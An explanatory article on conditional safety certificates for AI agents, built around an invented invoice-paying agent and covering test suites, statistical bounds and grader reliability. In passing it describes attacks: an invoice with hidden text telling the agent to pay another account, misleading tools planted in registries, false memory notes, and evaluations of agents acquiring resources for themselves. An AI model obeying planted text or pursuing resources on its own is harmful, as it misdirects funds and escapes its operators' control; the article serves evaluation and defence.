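# Conditional safety certificates for AI agents: what they cover and whether they carry over to new versions

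## What is a conditional safety certificate for an AI agent?

A conditional safety certificate is a statement that an AI agent, set up in one particular way, met a stated threshold on a defined set of tests, and that the result is valid only under listed conditions. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and software that let it carry out tasks over many steps. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, it can change a database, write to a customer or pay a bill. A company has to decide whether an agent is fit for such work before handing it over, and auditors, customers and regulators may want to see the grounds for that decision.

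Standards for aviation software, medical devices and cars already require structured verification before a product goes into use. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, found no counterpart for enterprise agents in regulated industries and proposed a "Trust Certificate". Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, had already suggested "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest degree of independence at which an agent may run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from a group around the non-profit MLCommons, calls its version a "Profile". In all three proposals, the claim about an agent applies to a specific setup, so changing the setup can void it.

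### The agent and its tests

In this invented example, a manufacturer uses an agent in its accounts department. Suppliers email their invoices, and the agent compares each one with the purchase order and the delivery record. If everything matches and the invoice is for €5,000 or less, the agent pays it. All other invoices go to a clerk.

The model in this agent is a large language model, which reads the invoice and produces the next step as text. Text alone moves no money. The harness is everything around the model that lets it act: the prompt containing the payment rules, the connections to the bank and the order database, the loop that feeds results back to the model, the memory of earlier invoices, the retries after a dropped connection, and the permissions. Many papers call it a "scaffold". The formula "agent = model + harness" is recent; *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study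 of eleven coding agents, credits an engineering series from the software company LangChain with making it popular early in 2026. The AI developer Anthropic draws the practical consequence in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*: anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. (An "evaluation harness" is something else, the infrastructure that runs the tests and grades them. It stays behind when the agent goes to work.)

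The payment limit shows why a description of the tested agent should include its harness. If the €5,000 limit is only in the prompt, the model may not follow it. If the payment tool rejects larger sums, the model cannot make a €6,000 payment, whatever it outputs. A good test result for an agent with the limit in the tool is therefore poor evidence about an agent with the same model but the limit only in the prompt.

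For this reason, testers record a configuration, meaning the exact model, settings, harness, tools and safeguards under test. In the glossary of OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the configuration extends "beyond the model name" and includes the conditions of the evaluation. Hsu and colleagues want the record for a deployed agent to include at least the model and its version, the harness with its policy settings, the catalogue of tools, the credentials and roles, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and when all this was in force. Credentials are on the list because an agent with read-only access in a closed test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live systems.

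A scenario is one test situation, with a starting state, a task, and a rule for deciding whether the agent behaved acceptably. In one scenario, the invoice agent must process a supplier's invoice for €4,800, but the order and the delivery record both show goods worth €4,200. The agent passes if no money leaves the account and the clerk receives the invoice with the discrepancy marked. The grader should check the bank ledger for payments, since the agent's closing message may be wrong. Anthropic likewise distinguishes a flight-booking agent's transcript, which may end with a confirmation, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers may run the same scenario several times, and each attempt is called a trial.

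The scenario suite is the full set of scenarios the certificate is based on, 300 in the example. Hsu and colleagues want such a set to mix routine work with situations that may expose failures. For the invoice agent, that would mean plain matching invoices, invoices just above the limit, a bank connection that fails halfway through a payment, outdated supplier records, a clerk who does not respond, and an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to pay a different account. The routine cases are as necessary as the others because an agent that never paid anyone would pass every fraud scenario but be useless.

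### Two meanings of "conditional"

A conditional certificate is a claim that holds only under listed conditions. People in this field also use "conditional" for a mostly unrelated idea, the conditional verdict. This is a grade between approval and rejection that allows use only after a further requirement is met.

Hsu and colleagues have worked out the idea of a claim with conditions in most detail. They write the scope of a claim about a deployment D as

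S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the degree of autonomy, O the setting in which the agent works, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and the prohibited kinds of action, and C the controls around the agent. A Profile joins this scope to the evidence, a set of minimum requirements or "floors", the terms of validity, and the identity and signatures of those who issue it. The terms of validity consist of a time window and a list of changes that void the claim or require partial retesting. Their specimen Profile for a coding agent lasts one month, or until any material change to the model, the tooling or the controls, if that comes sooner. It also spells out what lies outside the claim, such as work on customer-facing systems.

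One of their hypothetical cases is close to the invoice agent. A bank uses an agent to sort out payments that have gone wrong. The agent may read, analyse, draft and make internal notes, but its Profile prohibits moving funds. When the vendor ships a new model version, which is on the list of voiding changes, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. Nobody has found a fault in the agent, but the bank no longer has a basis for its claim.

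A conditional verdict, by contrast, reflects how well the agent did. An agent that does very well can receive full approval, but its certificate is still conditional because the approval covers only the tested configuration and the stated uses. An agent with a middling score gets a conditional verdict, and its certificate has the same limits plus the extra requirement. The phrase "conditionally certified" on a vendor's website could refer to either case.

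### The Trust Certificate as a specimen

The proposal by Tuan and Sanyal is a useful example because it contains both kinds of condition and attaches numbers to the verdict. It is a design written for the agent platform FAOS, and it is not disinterested, since the paper discloses that Tuan founded the company that develops FAOS.

The design starts from an operational envelope, the space in which the agent has authority to work and the tests apply. The envelope has five parts. The paper gives them for a compliance analyst, an agent that watches for money laundering, and the last column gives them for the invented invoice agent.

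| Part of the envelope | Compliance analyst | Invoice agent (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions: what the agent may do | Flag suspicious activity, file reports on large cash transactions and suspicious activity, escalate; not approve loans or execute trades | Read invoices, look up orders, pay up to €5,000, refer to a clerk; not add suppliers or change bank details |
| Domains: the subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, customer identity checks, sanctions | Supplier invoices of one company |
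| Safety properties: what must hold in every run | Never disclose a suspicious-activity report to its subject; always verify identity before account access | Never pay an invoice twice; never pay an account that is not on file |
| Governance rules: regulations that bind its decisions | US financial regulations and supervisory guidance | Tax and accounting law |
| Autonomy level | L2 | L2 |

The autonomy levels run from L0 to L3. At L0 the agent only recommends, and a person approves each action. At L1 the agent proposes a plan, and a person approves it. At L2 the agent acts within its boundaries and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3 the agent acts alone within the envelope and reports afterwards.

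A run complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is among the permissions, the subject is within the domains, and all safety properties and governance rules hold. Tuan and Sanyal require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each higher autonomy level, but the level is not part of the compliance check.

The certificate itself has six components:

C = ⟨E, S, R, V, t, sig⟩

The certificate contains the envelope (E), the scenarios that the testers ran (S), the result of each scenario with the grader's judgement (R), the verdict (V), the time of certification (t), and a cryptographic signature (sig) that ties the certificate to one version of the agent. The verdict depends only on the pass rate.

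| Pass rate | Passes out of 300 (illustration) | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 285 to 300 | Approved | The agent may go into production |
| 80% to below 95% | 240 to 284 | Conditional | An authorised person must review and approve it first |
| Below 80% | 0 to 239 | Rejected | The platform blocks it |

In the proposed design, the platform's infrastructure would enforce the consequence of a verdict so that application code could not bypass it. But the design sets no criteria for the human review that a conditional verdict requires, and the review does not change the agent. An invoice agent that failed 60 of 300 scenarios could start paying suppliers, unchanged, once the reviewer approved it.

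The pass rate also fits badly with the envelope, whose safety properties are supposed to hold in every run. An agent can break them in 15 of 300 scenarios and still earn approval, and a payment into a fraudster's account counts the same as a badly worded note to the clerk. Hsu and colleagues avoid this with their floors. A single failed safety floor prevents a Profile from being issued, however high the average performance. The pass mark should also rise with the autonomy level, but Tuan and Sanyal give only one pair of figures, 95% and 80%. They call these thresholds "illustrative engineering parameters" that nobody has yet calibrated against incidents in real use, and no agent in their pilot reached 95%.

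A well-formed certificate must also meet four design requirements, including completeness and freshness. Completeness means that the scenarios test at least 95% of the requirements in every applicable regulatory framework. This threshold is separate from the pass mark, which is also 95%. If 40 rules applied to the invoice agent, at least 38 would need a scenario, whatever the agent's score. Freshness means that the certificate has a maximum age, which the paper doesn't specify, and that the agent must be verified again when its code or the underlying ontology changes. The ontology is a formal description of an industry's concepts, rules and limits, from which the method derives its scenarios.

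Version binding ties the signature to a hash of the code (a short value that changes when the code does), the model version and the ontology version. A change to any of them invalidates the certificate. Whether these three are enough depends on where a company keeps its settings. If the €5,000 limit sits in a file outside the hashed code, someone could raise it to €50,000 and the certificate would still appear to match. Non-transferability means that a certificate for one agent does not cover another, even a similar one. Tuan and Sanyal present all four as preconditions and state that the pilot does not validate them.

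The six components do not include an independent issuer. This matters for the name "certificate" because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as "third-party attestation". *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum (IAF), repeats this definition. Attestation here means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that something has met specified requirements. (Computer security uses the word more narrowly, for signed evidence of which software is running.) According to the glossary entry in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, the ISO term for a company's attestation of its own product is "declaration", and such an assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. A Trust Certificate that the manufacturer issued for its own invoice agent would therefore be a declaration. Feng and colleagues would have certificates issued by a third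 party, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a specialised company. Hsu and colleagues allow self-testing but label it, and reserve their highest level of assurance for tests by a qualified independent assessor.

### Related documents

An evaluation report describes a test and its results. OpenAI wants such reports to state the claim being tested, the system, the number of attempts and amount of computing allowed, and the checks for distorted results. A certificate adds a decision on whether the results meet a threshold, and the conditions under which that decision lapses.

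A safety case, as Feng and colleagues describe it, is an argument that sets the objectives a system must meet to count as safe, gives evidence that the system meets them, and states the scope within which the argument holds. A certificate can serve as one piece of that evidence, but grading an agent on 300 scenarios does not show why those scenarios were the right ones.

A certificate for a management system covers the company. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, accredited auditors check whether an organisation has sound roles, policies and processes. Hsu and colleagues point out that the standard does not cover how any particular agent behaves. The manufacturer could hold such a certificate without having tested its invoice agent in a single scenario.

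Suppose the manufacturer's finance director receives a certificate for the agent itself, with passes on 290 of 300 test invoices and the verdict "Approved". She has to work out what those passes show about how often the agent will make a bad payment. She also has to find out which system they apply to, because the model's developer may have released an update since the tests and her own staff may have connected a new tool. Some of next month's invoices will be unlike any of the 300, so she needs to know how far the result applies to them.

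## What does a pass on defined scenarios entitle anyone to conclude?

The finance director's certificate records 290 passes on 300 test invoices. Those runs are over, and she has to decide about invoices that have not arrived yet. A test result supports a conclusion about future work only in a form like this:

*Configuration C, on situations drawn from distribution D and scored by rule R, fails at a rate below p, with confidence 1 − α.*

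The failure rate is the probability that a run drawn from D ends in behaviour that is unacceptable under R. The symbol α is the risk of error that the testers accept, usually 5%. To make a complete claim about the invoice agent (its figures are invented), the testers would name the model, prompt, payment tool and permissions. They would then state, with 95% confidence, that this setup fails on fewer than 5.6% of invoices picked at random from those that arrived between January and June. A failure would be a wrong payment in the bank ledger or a discrepancy that never reached the clerk. A vendor will be tempted to shorten this claim to "97% safe", which omits the setup, the invoices sampled, the definition of failure and the confidence level.

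If C is omitted, the rate refers only to a product name, and readers will apply it to whatever the vendor sells under that name today. A position paper on deploying agents, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), treats the model as a fixed black box, so developers must estimate the model's probabilities again from new runs after it is updated or replaced.

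D and R matter because a failure rate does not belong to the model alone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the measured rate also depends on the test procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the way of sampling. Changing any of these changes the number while the model stays the same. Without D, a reader cannot tell whether "3% of invoices" means ordinary invoices or the worst ones the testers could devise. Without R, she cannot tell whether a missing note to the clerk counted as a failure. (Graders also make mistakes, which adds an error of its own.)

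Without p, a certificate shows only that the agent passed. Without a confidence level, 10 clean runs look as good as 300, because the observed failure rate is zero in both cases. At 95% confidence, 10 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 26%.

### A fixed list and a random sample

If testers write all 300 scenarios by hand, a pass covers only those 300 situations. An invoice outside the list had no chance of being included, so the results give no statistical basis for a claim about it. Tuan and Sanyal's Trust Certificate has this limit, even though its scenarios must cover nearly all the applicable rules. Measuring coverage is useful because it exposes untested rules, but 285 passes out of 300 can't be used to estimate how often the agent will fail at work.

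A random sample supports a broader conclusion than a set of defined scenarios. The testers declare a population, say the 60,000 invoices that arrived between January and June, and pick 300 at random. For each one, they restore the order book and delivery records as they stood on the day it arrived, then run the agent. Every invoice had the same chance of selection, so the failure rate in the sample is evidence of the failure rate across all 60,000. Applying that result to later invoices requires separate evidence that they resemble these.

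Random sampling can miss rare cases that a hand-written list can include deliberately. If one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of containing any fraud. A company concerned about fraud can declare two distributions, one of ordinary invoices and one of fraud attempts, then sample each and publish a separate rate for each. The second distribution requires a procedure that generates fraud attempts at random, and the resulting rate applies only to the kinds of attempts the procedure generates.

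### From a test result to an upper bound

The simplest case is a clean sheet, a test without a single failure. If the agent's failure rate is p, one run passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean sheet unlikely. The testers look for the rate at which its probability drops to α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, and therefore p = 1 − α^(1/n)

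If an agent completes n runs without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above 1 − α^(1/n), because any higher rate would produce no failures with a probability below α. With n = 300 and α = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1.0%. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this bound. Kaur similarly finds that testers need 299 trials without a failure to certify a rate below 1% with at most a 5% risk of doing so wrongly.

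When some runs fail, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934 and rests on the same reasoning. It is the rate at which k or fewer failures in n runs would have a probability of exactly α:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. Software solves the equation with a quantile of the beta distribution, Beta⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, n − k). *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form to bound the share of attacks that a filter misses. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies in simulators, uses it instead of the textbook interval based on the normal distribution because the beta form's guarantee holds for any number of runs. The textbook interval is badly misleading when no run fails, because its width shrinks to zero and it implies a failure rate of exactly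 0%.

The table gives the bound for the invoice agent, assuming 300 independent runs on a random sample. The last column converts the bound into failures per day for a very large company whose agent makes 10,000 runs a day.

| Failures in 300 runs | Pass rate | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 1.6% | 160 |
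| 5 | 98.3% | 3.5% | 350 |
| 10 | 96.7% | 5.6% | 560 |
| 15 | 95% | 7.6% | 760 |
| 60 | 80% | 24% | 2,400 |

An agent that just earns "Approved" at the 95% pass mark may therefore fail on 7.6% of invoices. One that just avoids rejection, at 80%, may fail on almost a quarter. Even an agent with a perfect score may fail 100 times a day. Whether the company can accept that depends on what counts as a failure under R.

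Testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one run fails, they need about 47,000. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs and runs 10,000 times a day will still fail once a day on average. Many agent evaluations have far fewer than 30,000 runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) studies a different problem, how to rank the actions agents take to recover from errors, and concludes that certifying a best action would typically take hundreds or thousands of runs per action, "far beyond current evaluation budgets".

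For a hand-written list, the formula only limits the average failure rate on that list. If the agent ran once on each of 300 fixed scenarios and never failed, that average is below 1.0% at 95% confidence, assuming the runs are independent. The company can use this bound to predict what would happen if it ran the same list again. One pass is very weak evidence about any single scenario, because the upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/1), or 95%. An agent that pays a duplicate invoice nine times out of ten still has a one in ten chance of passing a single test. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails a particular scenario less than 1% of the time, the testers would have to run it 299 times without a failure.

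### What the confidence level means

The 95% means that if testers used this method on many agents, the bound would fall below an agent's true failure rate in at most 5% of cases. It is not the probability that this agent is safe, which would also depend on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

Kaur calculates how far a test with no failures should shift such beliefs. Suppose an agent fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time. By Kaur's formula, 300 runs without a failure cut the odds in favour of the higher rate to about 22% of their earlier value. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 300 runs leave the odds at 86% of their earlier value, so the company has learned very little. At rates this low, a single failure is more informative than none. For a 520-prompt benchmark, Kaur calculates that one failure provides 1.7 times as much evidence as no failures when the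 higher of the two rates is 0.1%, but only about 0.7 times as much when it is 1%.

A test with no failures also gives no lower bound above zero on the failure rate. The result is consistent with both an agent that never fails and one that fails on 0.9% of invoices. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a practical limit of the Clopper–Pearson method: when harmful outputs are rare, testers need an exceedingly large sample to prove that their rate is above zero.

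The confidence level also assumes that the testers run only one test and fix its rules beforehand. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs without a failure. If the developers try ten variants with the same failure rate, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, and they can then certify that one. Tuning the prompt on the certification scenarios themselves is worse, since the agent has in effect seen the test in advance. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* addresses this by splitting its data into three parts, one for generating candidate prompts, one for certifying and choosing among them, and one only for the final evaluation.

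### Repeated runs that fail together

All these bounds require independent runs. *CORE-RL* resets its simulator to a fresh random state before each run so that nothing carries over. The steps within a run are not independent, because each depends on the steps before it, so testers should count a whole run as one observation. If the invoice agent takes twelve steps per invoice, 300 runs give 300 observations, not 3,600.

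If the 300 runs consist of 60 tasks, each repeated five times, and the agent either handles a task correctly every time or gets it wrong every time, the four extra runs per task add no information. The effective sample size is then 60, and the bound on the failure rate after no observed failures rises from 1.0% to 1 − 0.05^(1/60), about 4.9%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the general rule that a cluster of perfectly correlated scores counts as a single observation. Clusters can also form without repeats. If the 300 invoices came from only 20 suppliers, and the agent treated all the invoices of one supplier alike, the bound would be 13.9%.

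How strongly do repeats hang together in practice? Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per problem and prompt. On average, a model solved a problem in all five runs or in none of them for 79.7% of the problems. The correlation between runs on the same problem, ρ, had a median of 0.744. With R runs per problem, an analysis that treats every run as independent produces an interval too narrow by the factor

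√(1 + (R − 1)ρ)

which is about 2 for five runs. Resampling whole problems gave almost the same factor, 2.05. If the same ρ held for the invoice agent, its 300 runs would be worth about 75 independent ones, and the bound for a clean sheet would be roughly 3.9%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a clean sheet, though, since it contains no failures that could cluster. The safe course is to count the 60 tasks.

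Zhou and colleagues also found the opposite error. When the pooled interval was used to estimate how a model does on exactly these 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as it should be, because it treated lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise between runs. So a tester has to decide whether a certificate covers only the listed problems or a wider population of problems before computing its margin of error. For a population, even unlimited repeat runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model, so money for further runs is mostly better spent on new problems. These figures come from single-reply programming tasks at one low setting of randomness. An agent that works through many steps with changing tools may vary more from run to run.

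### A change in the mix of work

A failure rate is an average over kinds of cases, and it moves when their proportions move. Suppose the invoice agent fails on 10% of hard invoices, such as partial deliveries in a foreign currency, and on 0.1% of routine ones. If 5% of the work is hard, the overall rate is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

Then the company moves its regular suppliers to an electronic system that pays them without the agent. Hard invoices now make up 30% of those the agent still handles, and the failure rate rises to about 3.1%, even though the model, the harness and the rule haven't changed.

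This agent had about a one-in-six chance of processing 300 invoices from the old mix without a failure. It would then have received a certificate for a failure rate below 1.0%, which would have been true for the old mix, but its failure rate on the new mix is three times that limit. Checking the agent's version would not reveal the problem, because only D has changed.

A suite that mixes routine and difficult work, as Hsu and colleagues recommend, will usually contain a larger share of hard cases than real work does. If half of the 300 scenarios were hard, this agent would fail about 15 of them, a failure rate of 5% in the test compared with 0.6% at work. The pooled bound of 7.6% would apply only to the test's mix of cases. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026), on certifying heuristics that language models write, states that stratified or weighted samples need inference "matched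 to that design".

The remedy is to report each kind of case separately. A user who knows the failure rates for hard and routine invoices can then calculate the overall rate for her own mix. Separate samples can also support a bound that holds for every mix, though it is looser than the company's figure of 1.0%. If 150 random hard invoices and 150 random routine ones all pass, then neither failure rate is above 2.0% at 95% confidence, so the rate for any mix isn't either. The method helps only with kinds of cases that the testers thought to separate.

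### Statistical certificates in recent research

Researchers have begun to build certificates of this form, each with a declared distribution, for language models and parts of agents. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, studied how an agent chooses a tool. In open registries, anyone can publish a tool with any name and description. A retriever narrows a pool of 300 tools to ten, and a language model then picks one from its description.

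The distribution Yeon and colleagues declare is a procedure that inserts misleading tools into the pool. Another language model writes the tools, and fixed rules add labels that a real publisher could use, such as "v2" or "[official]". Each trial has up to ten rounds, with five tools inserted per round and adapted to the agent's last choice. A trial succeeds only if the agent makes an acceptable choice in every round. They ran 1,000 trials for each result, in five batches of 200, and computed Clopper–Pearson bounds at 95% confidence.

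In the undisturbed pool, the four tested models chose an acceptable tool 71% to 77% of the time. With tools that only looked more authoritative, or with near-duplicates that crowded out the right tool, the upper bound on the success rate fell to about 20%. Because these certificates put an upper bound on the success rate, they establish that tool selection is fragile, whereas a buyer would want a guarantee that the rate is at least some high figure.

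The fall from 77% to 20% also combines two changes: the distribution became hostile, and the rule now required ten good choices in a row. For one of the models facing authoritative-looking tools, the bound was 50% after one round and 20% after ten. Details of the distribution mattered as much. The ten-round bound was 37% when the inserted tools did not change in response to the agent's earlier choices. The bound was 39% with one inserted tool per round and 9% with ten. A reader who saw only "certified at 20%" would not know how much the bound depends on the number of rounds and the details of the distribution.

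Yeon and colleagues note that their five kinds of disturbance do not cover every possible one, that a stronger generator of misleading tools could push the bounds lower, and that a substantial change in the tool pool requires a new evaluation. The language model that graded the choices agreed with people on 93% of 200 outcomes, and correcting for its errors moved the two lowest bounds by at most five percentage points. The four models tested are also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the percentages should not be applied to today's leading systems.

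In *Lumos*, an overlapping group (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) designed a programming language for writing the declared distribution as code. A Lumos program picks elements at random from a network of concepts, turns them into a prompt or an image, queries the system, and passes the answer to a judge. It repeats this a set number of times and computes the bound. An auditor can read the program to see exactly which situations the claim covers.

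To keep the runs independent, Lumos requires all external tools to behave consistently and carry nothing over from one run to the next. The invoice agent would not meet these requirements because its harness remembers earlier invoices. Testers could clear the memory before each run, but the claim would then apply to an agent without memories.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that answer questions about images on simulated driving scenes, using 200 samples per specification. One test asked whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes because the road was always clear. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen2-VL's rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The researchers call this result a critical safety risk, but in the failure they print, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor. The specification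 counts that answer as a failure, though many passengers would consider it cautious. Some failures in the braking test were plainly dangerous, such as when the other model, Llava, reported a clear road with a barrier straight ahead.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested how often a model would keep an email address private when a prompt pressed for it, using 50 prompts for each of ten specifications. The results depended on which outputs the claim covered. When they judged one sampled reply per prompt, the interval for Qwen-3 was 94% to 99%. When they bounded the probability over all the replies the model could generate, the average interval was 52% to 76%. The higher figures apply only to the default way of choosing words, so a certificate based on them would have to list that setting under C. Lumos results also depend on how accurate the judge is, as its designers acknowledge. None of the models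 in these new tests acted as an agent with tools.

### From single runs to many attempts

Even if the failure rate of a single run is bounded, an agent may still fail when someone keeps trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that take an agent several steps, such as acquiring resources for itself. Evaluators often test these by starting the agent from a prepared state at each milestone. Here the agent's success is the bad outcome, and a clean sheet means the agent never got past any milestone.

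Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the example of a published test from 2024 in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent could be allowed, given these 40 failed runs, if the probability of completing the whole task must stay below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on how a failed attempt affects the agent.

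If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record of 40 clean runs covers 169 attempts. Those runs are consistent with a success probability as high as about 8.8% at each milestone, which makes the probability of passing four in a row 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Four consecutive passes could begin at 166 places within 169 attempts, so the total probability stays just under 1%. A more exact computer calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts. But if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it no longer needs four consecutive passes, and the same 40 clean runs cover only 10 attempts.

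The gap widens in longer campaigns. To show that the chance of completing a four-step task in a million attempts is below 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none.

Rather than declaring a population of situations, the model behind these numbers assumes that each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a fixed probability in the test, and that the probability in deployment is never higher, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the second assumption the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it. It can fail if the prepared states differ from those the agent reaches by itself, if the agent improves from one attempt to the next, or if attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose every attempt succeeds in the 1% of campaigns where some condition holds, and fails in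 the rest. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 1% success rate, which suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both at the first try, but the true chance is 1 in 100. The model also leaves out routes to the goal that bypass the milestones.

The same arithmetic would apply to a fraudster who needs several small successes before the invoice agent pays him. He has to start again with each invoice if the harness wipes the agent's memory in between. But if the harness keeps a false note he planted last week, he can build on it, and a test with no failures covers far fewer of his attempts.

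## How far can the scenarios and the scoring be trusted?

Every bound on the invoice agent's failure rate starts from a count of failures in 300 runs. That count is informative only if the scenarios include the situations that matter and the grader scored each run correctly. The formula for the bound doesn't account for missing scenarios or grading mistakes. An agent that pays duplicate invoices can pass all 300 runs if no scenario contains one, and an agent that makes wrong payments during the test can still pass if the grader overlooks them.

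A modest grading error can change a verdict. The finance director's certificate records 290 passes and 10 failures. If the grader missed half of all failures, the agent actually failed 20 times and its pass rate was 93.3%, below the 95% needed for approval.

### Rules that no scenario tests

Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial run in which an agent screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty conversion rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. A test suite of names without accents would not have revealed the fault.

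Their pilot measured how much a generated suite leaves out. It covered five combinations of industry and country, such as US healthcare and Vietnamese banking. For each combination, they took 25 requirements from legal sources and planted five faults in the agent's instructions, for a total of 125 requirements and 25 faults. One fault gave an insurer's solvency margin requirement as 80% instead of the correct 100%.

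A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote suites of 30 scenarios using four methods. The plain prompt gave only the agent's role and industry. The persona method crossed five types of user with six kinds of situation. The retrieval method added passages from the ontology, the formal description of an industry's rules. The ontology method supplied the ontology's full structure except for 30% of the regulatory rules, which Tuan and Sanyal held back so that the model could not copy them into tests. The model wrote three suites with each method for each combination, which made 60 suites and 1,800 scenarios.

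| Method | Requirements with a test | Faults with a relevant test | Faults detected when the test ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Persona | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Retrieval | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| Ontology | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The ontology method had the best coverage, 48.3%, but the framework requires 95% for a valid certificate. On average, a suite tested about 12 of 25 requirements, short of the 24 needed, although 30 scenarios were enough to cover all 25. The ontology method's lead over the persona method is statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, its leads over the plain prompt (p = 0.24) and retrieval could easily be due to chance. When two other models wrote the scenarios, the ontology method covered 40.3% and 30.1%.

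Adding more scenarios of the same sort may not help much. In Vietnamese banking, a single ontology suite covered about 12 requirements, and three suites together, with 90 scenarios, covered 14. None of the three tested customer identity checks, which the retrieval suites did. All four methods covered about 90% of a list of six attack types, so a buyer who looked only at the attack scenarios would think the ontology suites thorough.

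The 48.3% figure is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the scenarios and judged which requirements they tested. One author wrote both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, so the two may have the same gaps, and outside regulatory experts have not yet checked the list.

### A relevant test can still miss the fault

The last two columns of the table distinguish a suite that contains a relevant test from one that detects the fault when run. Suppose someone plants a fault in the invoice agent by changing its limit from €5,000 to €50,000. The suite has one invoice for €4,900 and another for €60,000. Both test the limit, but the faulty agent handles both correctly. Only an invoice between the two limits, such as one for €6,000, reveals the fault.

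For the ontology suites, the judge found a relevant test for 55% of the planted faults, but running the tests detected only 40%. Tuan and Sanyal at first suspected that broad coverage makes tests less precise, but the pattern did not hold with the other two generating models. The gap nearly closed with Gemma 4 (53% and 51%) and reversed with Qwen 2.5 (40% and 56%), so either some scenarios caught faults that nobody expected them to catch, or the judge made mistakes. The four methods did not differ significantly in fault detection, though with 25 faults only a large difference would have shown. Reading a list of scenarios is a poor way to predict which faults they will catch, so someone has to plant faults and run the tests to find out.

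### Running scripts before the agent

A failed run may also be the fault of the test. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, study tasks in which the facts change while an agent works, and they check each test environment before any agent enters it. In one task, an agent approves insurance claims. The right amount is

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

and the limit changes after the agent has first seen it. The agent may fail because it relied on the old limit. But the change may also have fired too early, or the grader may have compared the payment with the wrong limit.

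The checks use scripts in place of an AI model. A reference script completes the task correctly, which shows that the task is solvable. Deliberately deficient scripts, such as one that never rechecks the limit, lack the behaviour under test and must fail. If the claim minus the deductible is €800 and the limit falls from €2,000 to €1,500, the script that never rechecks the limit still approves the right amount, so that scenario cannot expose reliance on an old limit. Kadu and colleagues therefore run the scripts on every generated scenario as well as on the template. They also test the grader on damaged records it should reject and sound ones it should accept. If a check cannot run, they exclude the scenario from the evaluation.

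The reference scripts help readers interpret bad results. In a second task, booking a clinic appointment whose location changes, Claude Opus 5 failed all 16 scenarios when it got no reminder or update. Without a working script, a reader could reasonably suspect that the scenarios were impossible. The same model succeeded in 15 of 16 when the booking page displayed the new location.

Kadu and colleagues list what a passed check does not prove. An AI model may not find the route that a successful reference script used. The next batch of scenarios may not be solvable, even if today's are. A grader that rejects known kinds of damaged record may still accept other kinds.

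Tests of the team's own grader illustrate the last point. In one test, a language model that had seen excerpts of the rules but no code specified the damaged records, and the team built them. The grader accepted none of the 26 as clean. In another, an outside AI agent designed the cases and wrote the program that generated them. The grader accepted 12 of 39 damaged records as clean and rejected 3 of 16 sound ones. The team disputes 19 of the outside agent's expected verdicts but kept the original labels in its headline figures. During development, the team had also found 11 defects in its own machinery, 7 of them after the defective code had produced a verdict on a model.

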